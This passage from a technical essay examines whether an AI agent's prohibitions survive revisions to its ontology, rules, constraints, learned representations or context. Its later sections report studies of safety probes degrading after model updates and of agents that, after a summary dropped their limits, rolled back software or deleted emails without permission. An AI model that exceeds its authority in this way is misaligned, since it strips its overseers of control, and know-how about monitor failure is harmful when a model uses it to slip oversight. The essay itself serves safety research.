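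Curators usually compare versions of a schema with methods that need less computation. Botoeva and colleagues distinguish three approaches. Syntactic comparison, which most version control systems for software use, lists the blocks of text that appear in only one version. Structural comparison treats each version as an organised object, such as a class hierarchy or a set of definitions, and lists the parts that differ. Logical comparison covers only the logical consequences of each version. The table shows what each approach would typically report for four edits to T0.

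| Edit | Syntactic | Structural | Logical, over the old names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a line | Text removed and added | Nothing | Nothing |
| Replace Midazolam ⊑ Sedative with Midazolam ⊑ Sedative ⊓ Drug | A changed line | A second parent for midazolam | Nothing |
| R2: delete Midazolam ⊑ Sedative | A deleted line | Midazolam has lost a parent | Giving midazolam to a child is no longer forbidden |
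| R4: add Infant and Minor | Two added lines | Two new kinds of patient | Nothing |

Only logical comparison avoids flagging either of the first two edits, which are harmless. For R2, it is also the only approach whose output includes the prohibition. Structural comparison is more useful for R4, because a curator who sees two new kinds of patient may think to ask whether they are children, while a logical comparison over the old names gives no reason to ask. Since structural comparison takes little compute, a hospital should run it as well.

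### Giving each prohibition a name

Logical comparison is practical for acyclic terminologies in EL. In such a schema, each statement has a single concept name on its left-hand side, no name is on the left of more than one statement, and no name depends on itself through a chain of statements. According to Botoeva and colleagues, many biomedical schemas, including SNOMED CT, have this form or nearly have it.

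T0 does not, because its prohibition has a combination of concepts on the left. The hospital can solve this by giving the combination a name:

```
SedatesChild ≡ Administer ⊓ ∃drug.Sedative ⊓ ∃to.Child
```

The control program then refuses any act in SedatesChild. Every other prohibition gets a name of its own, and the program checks them all.

This form also makes it easier to see how an exact comparison can be fast. To check whether R3 widens the prohibition, the algorithm describes an act that the old schema does not place in SedatesChild but that is otherwise as specific as possible. An act falls outside the definition if it fails any one of the three conditions, so three descriptions are enough. In one, the recipient is a child and the drug belongs to every class except Sedative and Midazolam. The algorithm then checks whether the new schema places this act in SedatesChild. It does,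 because the drug is an antihistamine and R3 makes antihistamines sedatives. To find losses, the algorithm swaps the two schemas. After R2, an act that involves midazolam can fall outside the new definition but not the old one.

For acyclic EL, an exact test of whether additions are safe for a vocabulary also runs in polynomial time. Unlike the locality test, it never rejects a safe addition. The exact test mainly looks for chains of added statements that lead from one old name to another. The pharmacist's two statements, Antihistamine ⊑ CausesDrowsiness and CausesDrowsiness ⊑ Sedative, together form such a chain, so the test rejects the pair but accepts either one alone.

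### Experiments on the NCI Thesaurus

In *Logical Difference Computation with CEX2.5*, Konev, Ludwig and Wolter tried exact comparison on 71 consecutive versions of the National Cancer Institute's thesaurus, which has more than 60,000 axioms. They compared each version with the next on a desktop computer with 4 GiB of memory. Σ contained all the names the two versions shared, and the program searched for consequences that the newer version had gained.

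CEX lists a concept name as a left-hand witness if something new follows from belonging to the concept, and as a right-hand witness if something new belongs to it. CEX can compare answers to questions about particular things, such as whether a dose is forbidden, or to a wider class of database queries. These can check, for example, whether the same person prescribed and gave a dose, which no EL concept can express.

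The table shows the six comparisons for which Konev and colleagues give details. They chose these because the database queries revealed extra differences, so the six may not be typical.

| Newer version | Right-hand witnesses | Left-hand, particular things | Left-hand, database queries | Time, particular things | Time, database queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 03.12e | 49 | 289 | 1,747 | 15 s | 178 s |
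| 04.03n | 431 | 5,494 | 8,277 | 14 s | 14 s |
| 04.06i | 99 | 1,080 | 1,147 | 40 s | 48 s |
| 05.05d | 1,007 | 747 | 2,683 | 17 s | 514 s |
| 06.01c | 798 | 2,053 | 2,066 | 22 s | 450 s |
| 07.01d | 814 | 222 | 290 | 41 s | 41 s |

If each prohibition has a name, a widened prohibition is a right-hand witness, because new acts belong to it. Both kinds of question have the same right-hand witnesses, so a hospital that cares only about its prohibitions can use the faster comparison, which took at most 41 seconds in these six cases.

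Konev and colleagues also compared three consecutive versions of SNOMED CT from 2009 and 2010. Finding the witnesses took about 11 minutes on average, or 17 minutes with examples of the differences, and needed almost 3 GiB of memory. Even a hospital that revised its schema every day could run this check on each revision.

The experiments have two limits that matter for prohibitions. They covered only the part of each thesaurus that fits an acyclic, slightly extended form of EL. This language also has no ⊥, so it cannot express R6's declaration that no Administer act has a child as its recipient, and CEX would not detect that such a declaration had made a prohibition vacuous. The direction of the search is less of a problem. The hospital agent is most at risk from lost consequences, and CEX finds those if the user enters the versions in the opposite order.

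### How many differences a person must review

For questions about particular things, the left-hand and right-hand witnesses in the six comparisons add up to between 338 and 5,925 per revision, counting a name twice if it is on both lists. At one minute per entry, a curator would need almost 99 hours to review all 5,925.

The individual examples are at least short. Across all the experiments, CEX produced 687,813 examples, which contained 5.98 names on average and 98 at most, so the enormous examples that are possible in theory did not appear. The consequence that R2 removes, Administer ⊓ ∃drug.Midazolam ⊓ ∃to.Child ⊑ Forbidden, contains six names.

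Restricting Σ to the terms that occur in prohibitions would shorten the list, but the check would then miss R3, because Antihistamine is not one of them. A safer method uses two vocabularies, one for the facts in the records and one for the questions, which Botoeva and colleagues' definition of the query version allows:

```
Σ₁ (facts):       every name that can occur in the agent's records
Σ₂ (questions):   only the names of the prohibitions
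```

The check still considers every act the agent could record, but it reports a difference only if that difference changes which acts a prohibition bans. A hospital with 200 prohibitions would have at most 200 names to review for lost protection and 200 for wider bans, even if the revision changed thousands of other things. There would usually be far fewer, since most revisions leave most prohibitions unchanged. But one name can stand for many changes. If a curator moved 50 drugs out of Sedative, SedatesChild would appear once on the list, and someone would have to look at all 50.

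For acyclic EL, this check with two vocabularies also takes polynomial time.

### Tools for larger languages

A schema that needs "or", "not" or number restrictions is outside EL. According to Jung and colleagues, the only tools that summarise logical differences in more expressive languages do so through uniform interpolants. To find gains, such a tool forgets every name in the new schema that is outside Σ, and an ordinary reasoner then checks whether the old schema entails each remaining statement. Any statement the old schema does not entail is a gain, and swapping the two schemas gives the losses.

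This should work best for revisions that add few names, because there is little to forget. For R1, the tool has to forget only Teenager and Aged13To17. But a uniform interpolant may not exist, and nobody has found a practical way to decide whether one does for realistic schemas. One approximation keeps only consequences up to a chosen depth of nested roles. The prohibition in T0 has a depth of one, since it goes only from an act to a drug or a patient. A small limit may therefore be enough for rules like it.

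Another approximation looks only for differences of certain forms. Botoeva and colleagues describe a method that tests statements such as A ⊑ B, A ⊑ ¬B and A ⊑ ∃r.B with an ordinary reasoner. None of its forms has a combination of concepts on the left, so it would not notice the deletion of T0's prohibition. A later version lets the forms follow a grammar, and a hospital could use that idea to test one form in particular:

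```
Administer ⊓ ∃drug.X ⊓ ∃to.Y ⊑ Forbidden
```

X would run through every drug class and Y through every patient class. With 1,000 drug classes and 20 patient classes, this requires 20,000 ordinary entailment checks for each version of the schema. In effect, a program writes the protected list. This list would detect R2, R3, R5 and R6, as well as the addition of Analgesic ⊑ Sedative, which the handwritten list missed. It could still miss a change that affects only acts involving two drugs.

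There is little evidence about how much such approximations miss in practice. For one simple language designed for querying databases, Botoeva and colleagues report that a fast approximate comparison was incomplete in very few cases on real schemas. This result may not carry over to languages with negation and number restrictions.

### What a benchmark would have to contain

The best evidence for exact checks comes from medical terminologies, which mostly classify things and contain no prohibitions on an agent's actions. Agents' schemas may be much smaller, but they may also use richer languages and introduce new names more often. Researchers could test the checks on a benchmark of agents' schemas and their real revision histories. Systems like OaK, which revise their schemas in rounds, could supply both if their developers kept every draft.

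Each entry would need the successive versions of a schema, its prohibitions and the names that the agent's records used at the time. Researchers could then count how many names each revision adds and measure how long exact checks take. Wherever an exact check finishes, they could also use it to count the changed prohibitions that an approximation misses. If most of the schemas fit acyclic EL, there is little reason to use approximations. If many of them combine number restrictions, backward roles and names for individual things, no exact method can work for all of them, so the error rates of the approximations matter most.

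## What happens to prohibitions that have exceptions?

Many prohibitions have exceptions. For example, a hospital might forbid its agent to sedate a child unless somebody supervises. Such a prohibition may apply only because nothing in the schema or records proves that the exception holds. An addition to either can supply that proof and lift the prohibition. The guarantees of the first two views may therefore not carry over, because they come from description logic, where an addition never cancels an entailment.

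### Rules that depend on missing information

Suppose the hospital replaces the prohibition in T0 with a named class of acts and a prohibition on the unsupervised ones:

```
Administer ⊓ ∃drug.Sedative ⊓ ∃to.Child ⊑ SedatesChild
SedatesChild ⊓ ¬Supervised ⊑ Forbidden
```

If the records do not mention supervision, the open-world assumption leaves open whether the act is supervised. The agent cannot conclude that the act is forbidden, so it goes ahead, which is not what the hospital wants.

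The hospital needs the closed-world assumption, under which whatever nobody can prove counts as false. Rule languages express it with default negation, written "not":

```
Forbidden(x) ← SedatesChild(x), not Supervised(x)
```

The rule's conclusion is on the left and its conditions are on the right. The condition *not Supervised(x)* holds if there is no proof that x is supervised, whereas ¬Supervised(x) requires a proof that x is not supervised. With this rule, the agent refuses to sedate a child when the records contain nothing about supervision.

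### A new kind of supervision

The ward then installs cameras, and a curator adds one statement with a new name:

```
RemotelyMonitored ⊑ Supervised
```

Like R4, this revision is a conservative extension and passes the locality test. Suppose the agent plans to give Anna midazolam and records the act, dose3, as RemotelyMonitored.

1. Under both schemas, dose3 belongs to SedatesChild.
2. Under the old schema, nothing proves that dose3 is supervised, so the rule forbids it.
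3. Under the new schema, dose3 is supervised, so the rule no longer applies and the agent gives Anna the drug.

The curator may be right that a camera is enough, but nobody considered whether it is enough when sedating a child, and neither check prompted anyone to.

This is the reverse of R4, where new patients lost protection because nobody had linked Minor to Child. Here the link causes the harm, and leaving it out would have been safe.

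The older guarantees still cover part of the problem when the rule takes its facts from the schema and adds nothing back to it. If two schemas agree in the query version over Σ, then from any records that use only names in Σ, the same acts can be proved supervised under both, so the rule forbids the same acts. The guarantees don't cover records that use new names.

The hospital can close this gap by allowing new names in the records it compares and looking for acts that only the old schema forbids. This comparison finds dose3 because the old rule forbids sedating a child under any unfamiliar kind of supervision. The same comparison could not detect R4.

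### Strong equivalence

Sometimes the hospital will want to rewrite the rules themselves without changing their effect. In description logic, two schemas with the same models stay interchangeable whatever anyone adds to both. Rules with default negation do not have this property. *Alternative Characterizations for Strong Equivalence of Logic Programs* gives a very simple pair of programs, which in hospital terms, for a single dose, are:

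```
Program 1:   Forbidden
Program 2:   Forbidden ← not Supervised
```

Both programs forbid the dose. If the hospital adds the fact Supervised to each, only the first still does.

Answer sets are the standard way to define the conclusions of such programs. To test whether a set of statements is an answer set, we assume that exactly those statements are true. We then delete every rule with a "not" condition that this assumption makes false, and remove the "not" conditions from the other rules. The set is an answer set if it satisfies the remaining rules and no smaller set does. Each program has exactly one answer set, {Forbidden}.

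Two programs P₁ and P₂ are strongly equivalent if they have the same answer sets after any addition. With AS(P) for the answer sets of P, the condition is:

```
For every program R:   AS(P₁ ∪ R) = AS(P₂ ∪ R)
```

Lifschitz (2021), in *Here and There with Arithmetic*, informally describes strongly equivalent programs as having "the same meaning in any context". Nobody can test every R, but Lifschitz, Pearce and Valverde proved that a finite comparison is enough for programs without variables. The comparison uses pairs of sets (X, Y), with X contained in Y. A pair is a model of a program if Y satisfies the program and X satisfies the rules that remain after evaluating the "not" conditions against Y. Programs are strongly equivalent exactly when they have the same models of this kind. The pair ({Supervised}, {Supervised}) is a model of Program 2 but not of Program 1, which requires Forbidden.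 The pair also shows that the two programs give different results when the fact Supervised is added to both.

Strong equivalence is a good test for a rewrite that should change nothing, but it is too strict for most revisions. The statement about cameras fails it, but so does R1's harmless definition of a teenager. A weaker version, relativized equivalence, covers only additions written in a chosen vocabulary. If that vocabulary contains only the old names, the statement about cameras passes again.

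### Names that nobody can safely remove

Default negation also makes it harder to retire a name. In description logic, the result of forgetting a name may be infinitely long, but with default negation a suitable result may not exist.

Let P be a program, V the set of names to forget, and F a program without those names that is meant to replace P. Ideally, F would behave like P whatever rules the hospital adds later. This condition is called strong persistence:

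```
For every program R without names in V:
AS(F ∪ R) = AS(P ∪ R), after deleting the names in V from the answer sets
```

Gonçalves, Knorr and Leite (2016), in *You Can’t Always Forget What You Want*, proved that no method of forgetting can always achieve this, for any class of programs that includes all normal programs. A normal program is one whose rules have at most one conclusion each and whose conditions contain at most one "not" each. Their proof uses a program of four rules. In a hospital version, a nurse watches the patient by day and a camera does so by night:

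```
Nurse  ← Day
Camera ← Night
Day    ← not Night
Night  ← not Day
```

The answer sets are {Day, Nurse} and {Night, Camera}. Suppose the hospital wants to forget Day and Night, and F is a perfect replacement. The table shows the answer sets that F must have after various additions.

| Addition | Required answer sets |
|---|---|
| Nothing | {Nurse} and {Camera} |
| Nurse ← Camera and Camera ← Nurse | {Nurse, Camera} |
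| Nurse | {Nurse} and {Nurse, Camera} |
| Camera | {Camera} and {Nurse, Camera} |

The set {Nurse, Camera} must satisfy F, because it is an answer set after some additions. But it must not be an answer set when nothing is added. Some smaller set must therefore satisfy the rules that remain when we test {Nurse, Camera}. There are three candidates, and each leads to a contradiction:

- **The empty set** also satisfies the two rules in the second row, so {Nurse, Camera} would not be an answer set there.
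- **{Nurse}** also satisfies the addition in the third row, with the same result.
- **{Camera}** does the same in the fourth row.

So F cannot exist. The hospital could forget Day alone, Night alone, or Day, Night and Nurse together, but it could not forget Day and Night while keeping Nurse.

The same paper gives an exact criterion for when forgetting is possible, although checking it can take a great deal of computation. You can always forget a single name from a normal program, but the result may not be a normal program, so this guarantee may not cover the next name. Jung and colleagues report that forgetting is also always possible if later additions are only facts. A hospital that adds patient records but never new rules therefore avoids the problem.

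If the hospital has to forget a name anyway, it can choose which guarantee to give up. *When You Must Forget* (Gonçalves, Knorr and colleagues, 2017) compares three methods. The first keeps every answer set but may add new ones. The second adds none but may lose some. The third keeps the present answer sets exactly but may lose some after later additions.

For prohibitions, new answer sets can be dangerous. In the example, the first method introduces {Nurse, Camera}. Suppose the hospital later requires both kinds of supervision:

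```
Forbidden ← not Nurse
Forbidden ← not Camera
```

With the original program, every answer set contains Forbidden, because there is never both a nurse and a camera. The first method produces the answer set {Nurse, Camera}, which does not contain Forbidden, so an agent that refuses only what every answer set forbids would now give the dose. Such an agent should use the second or third method, neither of which can lose a prohibition of this kind. An agent that refuses whatever at least one answer set forbids should use the first method.

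### Constraints on recorded data

Many organisations check their data with SHACL, a constraint language that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standardised in 2017. A SHACL constraint can require every act in SedatesChild to be Supervised. If the agent records a plan to sedate a child but doesn't record any supervision, the check reports a violation, and the control program can block the act. The description-logic statement SedatesChild ⊑ Supervised would instead imply, from the same record, that the act is supervised.

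SHACL treats the recorded data as complete, but the schema still affects the result. Under W3C's *SHACL 1.2 Core* (2026), an item counts as a member of its recorded classes and all classes above them. Placing RemotelyMonitored under Supervised therefore makes dose3 pass the check.

Richer schemas can also cause problems by implying that unrecorded things exist. Oudshoorn, Ortiz and Šimkus (2025), in *SHACL validation in the presence of ontologies*, describe a man whose only recorded pet is a hamster, so he satisfies a constraint that all his pets are hamsters. If the schema adds that every pet owner has a pet, one standard way of completing the data adds a second pet of unknown species, and he fails. In the hospital, a supervisor added this way, with no recorded training, could block a properly supervised dose. Their method adds as few new things as possible, but checking can take exponential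 time even for very simple schemas.

In *Rewrite Once, Validate Anywhere*, Oudshoorn, Gorczyca and Arndt (2026) avoid invented things by restricting what the schema may state. T0 meets their restrictions. Their program builds the schema's consequences into the constraints, which then work for any later data. After the revision, the hospital's constraint would require each act to be "Supervised or RemotelyMonitored". A curator who compares the compiled constraints before and after a revision can therefore see that the exception has grown.

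Constraints can also fail because the data change. In *SHACL Validation under Graph Updates*, Ahmetaj, Konstantinidis and colleagues (2025) ask whether an update is safe for all valid data, not just the current data. In their example, a hospital requires every address to have a house number and then deletes patients' house numbers for privacy, which breaks the constraint. Their method rewrites the constraint to include the effect of the update, then searches for data that satisfy the original constraint but not the rewritten one. The table applies this method to two updates of the supervision records.

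| Update | Rewritten requirement for SedatesChild acts | Can valid data become invalid? |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the label Supervised from acts with only a trainee present | Supervised and not TraineeOnly | Yes |
| Add the label Supervised to all RemotelyMonitored acts | Supervised or RemotelyMonitored | No |

The second update passes because it makes the constraint easier to satisfy, which is the change to worry about in a prohibition. The hospital could detect it by running the test in the opposite direction, looking for data that satisfy the rewritten constraint but violate the original.

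No program can decide the general problem, even for ordinary SHACL, but Ahmetaj and colleagues identify restricted versions that are decidable. They tested a prototype on randomly generated constraints and updates. With 10 groups of constraints, the running time grew linearly as update actions rose from 1 to 200. With 20 actions, it grew exponentially as groups rose from 10 to 70. The theorem prover found no answer in 16% of cases in the first experiment and 8% in the second. A hospital should treat such cases as failures, since nobody has proved the update safe.

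### Avoiding default negation

Defenders of the first two views can reply that prohibitions do not need default negation. The hospital could make the absence of supervision a positive condition with its own protected name:

```
SedatesChild ⊓ Unsupervised ⊑ Forbidden
```

No addition can now cancel the prohibition, so the earlier guarantees apply again. The limit on forgetting also disappears, because forgetting with strong persistence is always possible in programs of simple rules without "not". Gonçalves and his co-authors give this result little weight because default negation is so important in answer set programming, but the result matters more if the hospital can do without "not".

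The drawback is that somebody has to record every unsupervised act as Unsupervised. If a nurse forgets, the agent sedates the child. The control program could refuse to act until the records settle whether the act is supervised, but this refusal again depends on information being missing. If the program accepts conclusions drawn from the schema, the statement about cameras settles the question for dose3, and the agent gives the dose.

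The other reply is to keep default negation but close the list of exceptions. The rule would name each accepted kind of supervision:

```
Forbidden(x) ← SedatesChild(x), not NursePresent(x), not DoctorPresent(x)
```

Placing RemotelyMonitored under Supervised no longer affects the prohibition. A curator could still place RemotelyMonitored under NursePresent, so the control program should accept only labels that staff or trusted devices entered directly, not labels inferred from the schema.

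Closing the list within the description logic, for example by stating that Supervised consists of NursePresent and DoctorPresent, is not enough. If the rule still depends only on whether an act is supervised, the statement about cameras lifts the prohibition as before. The reasoner would infer that a nurse or doctor is present whenever there is remote monitoring.

A closed list needs more upkeep. If the ward starts recording HeadNursePresent instead of NursePresent, the agent will refuse to sedate children, including any who urgently need the drug, until somebody updates the rule. But staff will notice these refusals, whereas an exception that has grown too wide may go unnoticed until a child is harmed. For a prohibition like this one, the closed list is probably the better choice, provided a doctor can give the drug when the agent refuses.

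## Do the checks apply when an agent's concepts are not written down?

Most AI agents have no TBox. A language model or a robot's controller learns its concepts in training and stores them as patterns in its numerical parameters, so developers who update it have no old and new lists of statements to compare. Some researchers therefore put an explicit schema between the learned model and its actions, so that a reasoner can check each proposed action. The objection is that the learned model still decides which things count as sedatives or children, so the concepts that matter would be inside the network, and comparing schemas would not detect changes to them.

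### Robot plans checked against an ontology

*Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents VIRF, a system for household robots that works much like the hospital agent. A language model proposes a plan, and other models turn camera images into an ABox that records each object's class, material and state. A reasoner then tests every step against a safety ontology in OWL 2. If a step is unsafe, VIRF turns the reasoner's proof into an explanation, for example that the microwave is on and the pot is metal, which could cause sparks. The language model uses this explanation to revise the plan. If the records do not settle whether a step is safe, VIRF asks the user instead of treating missing information as permission.

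A language model drafted the ontology's axioms from safety documents and cited the sentences that supported each one. A human expert then accepted, corrected or rejected the draft. This process produced 92 axioms in two days. The table shows results on simulated household tasks.

| System | Hazardous plans | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 11.9% | 56.8% |
| Planner with the safety rules in its instructions | 0.9% | 70.5% |
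| VIRF without explanations | 0.0% | 63.4% |
| VIRF with only the axioms drafted from documents | 11.0% | 57.8% |
| Full VIRF | 0.0% | 77.3% |

Giving the planner the rules as text produced most of the safety gain, and the reasoner removed the remaining hazards. The fourth row is a crude experiment on schema change. It kept the reasoner unchanged but removed the axioms from VIRF's other, manual source, and the system was then hardly safer than the planner alone.

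### Layers that assume a fixed schema

Wu and colleagues list the fixed ontology among VIRF's limitations. They suggest that future systems could learn a rule from experience, verify it and write it into the TBox. Such a system would need the checks from the first two views, because a new axiom can be consistent with the robot's experience and still leave an old prohibition with nothing to apply to.

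A second design builds the schema into the agent's tools. *Ontology-to-tools compilation for executable semantic constraint enforcement in LLM agents* (Zhou, Butler and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that reads a TBox and writes a set of functions from it. A second agent can add facts to a database only by calling these functions, which reject any call that breaks an axiom and return the reason. The researchers used the method to extract chemical recipes from 30 papers. The agent recorded 80.8% of the facts it should have found, and 84.4% of the facts it recorded were correct.

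They did not test what happens when the ontology changes, and they name this as the first task for future work. The test would be informative for two reasons. First, the functions follow the formal axioms, but the agent's instructions also draw on plain-English comments in the ontology, such as notes on which cases a class excludes. Editing a comment changes no logical consequence, so the edit would pass a conservativity check, but the agent might start classifying things differently. Second, a language model writes the functions, so rewriting them after even a harmless revision could introduce a programming error.

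*Semantic Fusion* (Zaichyk, 2026) gives a stronger guarantee for groups of agents. Each agent works with a slice of one global ontology O, and a proposed change enters the shared memory only if it conforms to O. Zaichyk proves that each agent's local behaviour matches the behaviour of the whole system as seen through its slice, so engineers can verify safety properties locally. A simulation with 250 agents made over 11,000 validated updates. But while the shared memory M(t) is a function of time in this model, O has no time index, so the theorem does not cover a move from one ontology to another.

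SecureGARD does revise its TBox, but only before deployment and within a fixed vocabulary.

### From an object to a concept name

VIRF's rate of 0% also depends on a correct ABox. Wu and colleagues measured it with hand-checked records to test the reasoning separately from the perception. The robot's perception was 76.3% accurate on 30 scenes. The microwave rule needs three facts: the pot is metal, it is in the microwave, and the microwave is on. If the robot got each fact right 76.3% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all three right 44% of the time.

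Some perception errors are easy to catch. When the researchers added contradictory records, such as an object that was both plastic and metal, or left a liquid unidentified, VIRF responded with a question every time. A wrong but consistent record is more dangerous. If the robot records a metal pot as plastic, nothing in the ABox contradicts this, and the reasoner approves the plan.

Updating a learned model can create many such errors at once. Suppose the hospital replaces its barcode reader with a camera and an image classifier, and an update makes the classifier label one manufacturer's midazolam as an antihistamine. As with the swapped barcodes, comparing schemas would not reveal the error. Developers may update a classifier every few months, much more often than barcodes change.

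### Probes after a model update

Researchers can partly test whether concepts inside a network survive an update by using probes, simple classifiers that take the network's internal activations as input and estimate whether a concept applies. For example, a company might use a probe to flag harmful requests. If the company updates the network but keeps the old probe, the probe will work only if the new activations still represent harmfulness in much the same way.

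In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested probes for four concepts on two small language models. The main measure was AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random example of the concept higher than a random non-example. It is 1 for a perfect probe and 0.5 for guessing. After fine-tuning, which is further training on new data, AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Quantisation, which stores the network's numbers less precisely to save memory, caused a fall that large in only 1% to 3% of cases. The table combines both kinds of update.

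| Concept | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmful requests | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High-stakes situations | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Requests the model should refuse | 7.9% | 0.0% |

The concepts had mostly moved rather than disappeared. New probes trained on the updated networks recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan also repaired the old probes without any new labels. Let a(x) be the old network's activations for a text x, a′(x) the new network's, and h the old probe. By running both networks on the same texts, a program can learn a matrix A that turns new activations into approximations of old ones:

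```
Stale probe:       h( a′(x) )
Repaired probe:    h( A a′(x) ),   where A a′(x) ≈ a(x)
```

The matrix serves the same purpose as the third view's bridge axioms, since it translates the new representation into terms the old probe can use. It repaired all 111 stale cases in a separate test, although regaining half of the lost AUC was enough to count as a repair. The result fits the theory of natural latents, which gives conditions under which a translation must exist, but Duan did not test those conditions.

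Other measurements are more reassuring. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models, which had learned only to predict text, then tested the probes unchanged on chat and reasoning models built from those base models. The direction in the network that separates harmful from harmless requests had rotated by 17° to 35°, yet the probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the main test. A linear probe measures activations along one direction, so changes at right angles to it do not affect the probe's score.

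A large rotation is therefore weak evidence that a probe has failed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports on probes that detect whether a model represents its situation as a test. Between a base model and its later versions, the probe directions had a cosine similarity of 0.72 (about 44°) for a smaller model and 0.83 (about 34°) for a larger one. Among the later versions, the similarity was at least 0.998 (under 4°). Du (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found that the direction for truthfulness stayed similar between base and later models, while the direction for refusal changed and transferred poorly.

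Duan found that the probe for requests to refuse was the most stable. This seems to conflict with Du's result for refusal, but Duan started from models that had already learned to refuse. It is also likely that Du measured whether a model will refuse, while Duan measured whether a request is unsafe.

The position at which a probe reads activations also matters. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that probes for a text's authorship transferred well between base and final models when they read activations at the text, but that training had reorganised the information at the position where the model forms its answer. A prohibition depends on the information at both positions, so a probe that still recognises a sedative in the input does not show that the agent will act on that information.

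The worst case is a model still in training. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probe accuracy fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps. Realignment restored the probes' access to the stored information. But with one training objective, even new probes lost accuracy, so the information was gone and no translation could have recovered it.

### Stable rankings and unstable thresholds

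A probe used as a safeguard needs a threshold, and AUC does not depend on one. Suppose the scores of harmless and harmful requests follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and averages of 0 and 3. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of harmless requests. The table shows what happens if an update moves every score by the same amount.

| Change in every score | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests flagged | AUC |
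|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 75% | 0.98 |
| Up by 1.3 | 15% | 98% | 0.98 |
| Down by 1.3 | 0.01% | 26% | 0.98 |

In the last row, the probe misses about three quarters of the harmful requests, but the AUC is the same because harmful requests still score higher than harmless ones.

Real updates have similar effects. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then switched to later versions of the models. The share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in eight of the first nine tests. In a second set of nine, that share at least doubled in two tests and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUC never changed by more than 0.0058, so all 18 tests would have passed Duan's criteria.

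The repair that worked for AUC worked less well for the false-alarm rate. With one type of realignment matrix, the rate missed its target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests, and with another type it did so in 13 of 27. Choosing a new threshold using stored harmless prompts was simpler and returned the rate to about 1%. For a prohibition, how many harmful prompts the probe still catches matters more than the false-alarm rate, and checking this requires labelled harmful examples.

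A stable probe may also have been measuring the wrong thing from the start. Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of prompts that sounded harmful but were not. They partly detected alarming language, and they still did so after the model changed.

### Prohibitions lost in a summary

An agent can also lose a prohibition without any change to its network. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context. When a long task fills the context, the software replaces the earlier text with a summary that the model writes. If the operator's prohibition appears only in the earlier text, the summary can omit it. The summary is in effect a revised description of the agent's world, and no TBox records what the revision removed.

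*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) tested how much such a loss matters. Five models carried out simulated office and engineering tasks in which some actions were beyond the agent's authority. The researchers varied whether the summary kept the limits on that authority and whether the software offered the agent a way to exceed them. The table shows how often agents exceeded their authority in 1,200 runs.

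| | No forbidden action available | Forbidden action available |
|---|---|---|
| Limits kept | 0% | 9.3% |
| Limits omitted | 0% | 55.0% |

On ten further tasks, agents exceeded their authority in 62% of runs when the limits were missing and in none when they were present. Summarising itself did no harm if the summary kept the limits. On four of those tasks where violations were especially common, the violation rate was zero with such a summary and 87% with one that left the limits out. One task was to prepare a software rollback and wait for the release owner's approval. When the summary left out the need for approval, the agents went ahead in all 25 runs. They still had the right goal, so their work would have looked normal until they rolled back the software without approval.

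The researchers deliberately removed the limits, so these results show what happens when limits are lost, not how often that happens. Two other experiments measured the frequency. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave commercial models long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out one rule, and about two were missing after the tenth. In real sessions with users, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what not to touch about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can often recover its goal and progress from its files, but a prohibition may exist only in the conversation being summarized.

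Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, inserted constraints into long conversations and found that summaries kept only 17% of them. No method kept more than 28.6% of the constraints that were already in the source material. In another test, an agent had to suggest emails to delete but not delete any until told to. It deleted none in 100 sessions before the summary, but deleted some without permission in 30 of the 100 afterwards. The summary had omitted the constraint in 28 of those 30 sessions. Repeating the constraint in the next message reduced the number of sessions with unauthorized deletions only to 13, so an agent may violate a constraint even when it is in the context.

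Their remedy resembles the protected list of the second view. A separate program extracts the constraints, stores them outside the summary and adds them back each time, which preserved over 90% of them. This keeps the wording from being lost but does not solve the problem in R4. For example, a preserved rule against deleting emails does not settle whether the agent may move them to a folder that is automatically emptied every night.

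### Valid and viable protection

Preserving a rule is only part of protecting people from a robot. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes valid protection from viable protection. Protection is valid if the robot's active constraints still express the safety requirement in its current situation, and viable if the robot can still satisfy those constraints.

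Their thought experiments show how each can fail. A robot has to move a lamp whose cord is caught around the handle of a glass pitcher. It keeps its arm well away from the pitcher, as its rule requires, but pulls the pitcher off the table by the cord. The constraint was not valid, because the robot had not represented the link between the cord and the pitcher. In another case, the robot is interrupted before it can rinse a paint-covered cloth, and it later has to wipe a light-coloured chair. To lift the restriction on the cloth, the robot needs evidence that this particular cloth is clean, and a record marked "cleaned" is not enough.

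Viability can fail even if the constraint is right. A robot carrying a full container of water may detect a person in its path too late to stop without splashing them. Tsai and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds and spilled it. When the controller accounted for the water's movement, the arm took 0.87 seconds to stop and the water tilted much less.

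The paper argues for a research programme without testing it, but its distinction shows a limit of all the schema checks. The checks address only the part of validity that depends on written statements. Suppose the hospital agent has started a slow infusion of midazolam for a patient whose record says she is 31, and a clerk then corrects her age to 8. The prohibition now applies, and the agent refuses any further dose. But T0 contains nothing about how to stop an infusion safely or whom to call, so a revision could pass every check and still leave the agent with no safe way to comply.

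### Evidence that would settle the matter

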